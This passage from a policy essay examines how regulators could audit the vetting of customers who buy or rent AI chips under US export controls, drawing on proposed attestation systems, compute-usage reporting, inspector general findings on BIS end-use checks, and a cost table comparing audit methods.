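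A similar arrangement is about to start for AI companies themselves. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies hire the auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, so somebody else would need to recheck a sample of the audits. The evidence for such backchecks in Gujarat came from researchers who did not sell audits. Arguments from audit firms deserve some suspicion, because those firms would profit from a second layer of auditing.

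The main limit of using the chip audits to check compute customers is that renting a chip doesn't move it. If the trading company rented 5,000 chips for its hidden owner, an auditor who visited the next day would still find every server in place and working.

### Auditing the vetting itself

Avellar and Grunewald's second proposal is aimed at the customer. They wrote it before the November rule, for companies that sell chips, but most of it would also work for companies that rent them out.

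In high-risk cases, the seller would collect the customer's registration number, address, parent companies, real owners and their shares, directors, and the chips' intended use and location. It would screen the names against five sets of US government lists, probably with commercial software that also searches company filings for hidden links. It would then confirm on a standard attestation form that it had screened the customer, verified the real owners, and either found no warning signs or resolved and documented them. The seller would submit the form and supporting papers through a BIS website.

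For customers above a set size, an accredited auditor or software service would add a report in a fixed, machine-readable format. The report would cover the customer's ownership, the screening results, and any warning signs and how the seller dealt with them. It would also give the customer a risk rating of low, medium or high.

The website would then compare the reports with records that BIS already has, such as export licenses and shipping declarations. If a customer had received 2,000 chips and nobody had filed a report, the website would flag the gap. It would also flag duplicates and reports filed for the wrong building. BIS officers would read all the high-risk submissions and decide what to do about them.

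Avellar and Grunewald admit that a seller could avoid scrutiny by leaving out a customer, because sellers have to say which customers are large enough to need a report. They expect the automated matching to reduce this problem. It probably would for chip sales, because a shipment leaves a customs record that doesn't depend on the seller's report. They also concede that the screening software depends on the quality of its data and could miss a well-hidden owner. They rate these audits "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated buyer could get around them. They based this rating on their own judgment, not on a test.

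A bigger problem is that officers would read only the high-risk files, even though the last step is called "Human Review and Sampling". If a lax or corrupt auditor rated a bad customer low-risk, no official would open the file. Having officers also read a few hundred randomly chosen files from the low- and medium-risk groups would fix this fairly cheaply.

The matching also gets harder when the customer rents, because nothing crosses a border. The closest substitute is another of their proposals, an audit of how much computing power each cloud customer has used. The provider would calculate

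compute used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds running × number of chips

If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, a customer that ran 1,000 chips for 30 days would have used about 10^24 operations. The provider would report these figures twice a year and check that they added up to the chip-hours it had billed.

A dishonest provider could leave a customer out of both figures, but BIS would know from export records roughly how many chips the provider had. Ten thousand chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the reported customers used 4 million, the other 3.2 million were idle, used for the provider's own projects, or used by someone it hadn't reported. Power bills could help rule out the possibility that the chips were idle. Avellar and Grunewald add that providers would need to share information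 with one another, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could spread its work among several of them.

BIS would hold the names, owners and intended uses of every large customer instead of just yes-or-no answers, and foreign customers and privacy groups object to this. To keep its promise of privacy, a government could leave the reports with the intermediary and match them by account number instead of name. Officials would see, for example, that account 4,711 had rented 2,000 chips and had no vetting report. They would ask for a customer's name only when a report was missing.

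### How BIS has handled its own checks

Under all these proposals, BIS would supervise the private checkers, so its own record matters. BIS officers visit foreign buyers to see whether exported goods are where they should be. In 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general published two audits of these visits.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covered exports that might end up in Russia or Belarus, found that the staff who chose which shipments to check had no common method. One searched transactions up to a year old, and another went back five years. Most didn't say that they used the bureau's main guidance on what to target, and one wasn't familiar with it. The bureau made 676 of these checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It rated 38 unfavorable and 94 "unverified", meaning the officer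 couldn't complete the check. Because the staff picked shipments that looked risky, and used different methods to pick them, those numbers are a poor measure of how common violations are.

The auditors also reviewed the records of 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit in the agency's system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report. Supervisors set the final ratings from what was in that system. In many cases they were therefore relying on a colleague's word without seeing the evidence, as a regulator does with a yes-or-no attestation, even though they were entitled to see it.

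The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered China and Hong Kong. Over five years, BIS made or planned 642 checks of shipped goods, about one for every 14,600 of the 9.3 million exports. The audit found that 99 checks were still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff hadn't submitted the results for approval within the required five or ten days, and 38 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to put the Chinese companies from 13 unsatisfactory checks on its watch list, and it didn't open preliminary investigations after five checks when it should have.

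BIS managers learned about this only from the auditors. The computer system can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each record to see whether it is overdue. The audit recommended that BIS monitor the progress of checks and report on it to the head of enforcement, and BIS accepted both recommendations. It has since put each of the 13 companies on the watch list, opened an investigation, or done both.

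BIS carried out the great majority of the checks, and the 23 visits it missed in five years are less worrying than the lack of follow-up, because failed checks don't deter anyone if they have no consequences. A similar audit in 2020 had also found that checks were selected inconsistently and left open for years, so an agency can accept criticism and still have the same problems several years later. Avellar and Grunewald note that the administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but they doubt that this would fully close the gap in its resources.

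Given this record, BIS could probably run a small program of repeat checks on intermediaries if a law fixed the number of checks and required the agency to publish how many it had planned, completed and followed up. Without those figures, outsiders would have to rely on BIS's own account of its checks.

### Who the customer is and what it wants

Much of the November rule depends on facts that a second examiner can check, such as whether a company exists, where its headquarters are, who owns its ultimate parent, who pays its bills and how many chips it rents. Some cases are awkward, such as a company with founders in Beijing, staff in Singapore and a registered office in the Cayman Islands. But two competent examiners with the same records should usually agree.

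The exemption for recommender systems and the January rule's ban on military use both depend on what the customer does with the chips. The provider typically can't see the customer's code, and an examiner who repeats the check can rely only on the customer's own account and some indirect evidence.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the customer's declared purpose with its line of business, so that a small biology lab with a very large computing bill would attract attention. They rate this method "low" because a determined buyer can set up or buy a front company whose business would justify the bill. They also point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an unusual amount of computing power, so the bill may not stand out.

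Usage patterns help a little in working out what a customer is running. A video recommender is busiest when people are watching, while a large training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks. But recommenders need training too, and a customer could run a recommender for a month and then switch to something else, so two honest examiners could easily reach opposite conclusions from the same power readings.

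It would therefore be unfair to punish an intermediary for guessing a customer's purpose wrongly. The regulator can still check facts, such as whether the intermediary got a signed statement of purpose, compared it with the company's accounts, and asked questions when the usage didn't fit. An examiner can redo all of these steps. Only factual errors should decide whether an intermediary keeps its accreditation.

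### The methods applied to 10,000 customers

In the earlier example, an intermediary approved all 10,000 of its customers, including 100 it should have refused. Suppose 60 of those 100 have a false identity or an unacceptable owner whom a public registry would reveal. Another 20 have unacceptable owners who don't appear in any registry, and the last 20 are real companies with acceptable owners but a prohibited purpose.

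An examiner who re-performed 300 randomly chosen checks could recognize only the first 60, so the chance of catching this intermediary would be 84% rather than 95%. The examiner would have to re-perform about 490 checks to get back to 95%.

The costs below are guesses, except for the chip-counting estimate and the reward rates, which come from existing US laws. They are based on $100 for an official to read a file, $500 for an official to re-perform a check, and $5,000 for a convincing planted customer.

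| Method | What officials see | What it would catch | What it would miss | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare totals, prices and staff hours | Numbers without names | Checks skipped in bulk | A few sold passes | $50,000 |
| Match approvals with billing and chip-hours | Account numbers and usage | Customers nobody vetted | False passes with a complete file | $50,000 |
| Read 300 files | 300 customers' papers | Missing paperwork | False paperwork | $30,000 |
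| Re-perform 300 checks | 300 customers' records | Owners whom a registry reveals | Other hidden owners, purpose, most sold passes | $150,000 |
| Send 60 planted customers | No real customer's data | Careless vetting of strangers | Passes sold to friends | $300,000 |
| Have a second intermediary vet everyone | Two answers per customer | Careless mistakes, and bribes that only one of the two took | Records that fool both | $2 million |
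| Count approved customers who are later barred | Customers already under investigation | A very lax intermediary, after several years | Whatever investigators miss | One analyst's time |
| Reward whistleblowers | Records that an employee brings in | Sold passes that several employees know about | An owner who acts alone | 10% to 30% of the penalties collected |
| Count chips in data centers | Sites and serial numbers | Chips that someone has moved | Any customer who only rents | $2.5 million per million chips |

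The table has no separate row for cleared inspectors because using them is one way to do the re-performance. It would add the cost of background checks and travel, and the customers' records would stay on the intermediary's premises.

Comparing totals, matching the billing, re-performing 300 checks and sending 60 planted customers would together cost about $550,000 a year, or $55 per customer, compared with the $200 per customer that the intermediary spends on its own vetting. Most of the $55 is for the planted customers, so a regulator could save money by starting with 20 instead of 60.

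This package would still probably miss the intermediary that sold five passes. The best way to improve the odds is to re-perform every check where the stakes are highest, instead of a sample. If 100 of the 10,000 customers rent enough chips to cross the November threshold, officials could re-perform all 100 checks for $50,000. A corrupt intermediary could then no longer hope that the sample would miss a large customer whose real owner is in a registry.

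The buyer could respond by splitting its order among ten smaller accounts in different names. Each account would then be subject only to random sampling, with a 3% chance of inspection. But if all ten bills were paid from the same bank account, matching the billing records could reveal the connection before anyone opens a file.
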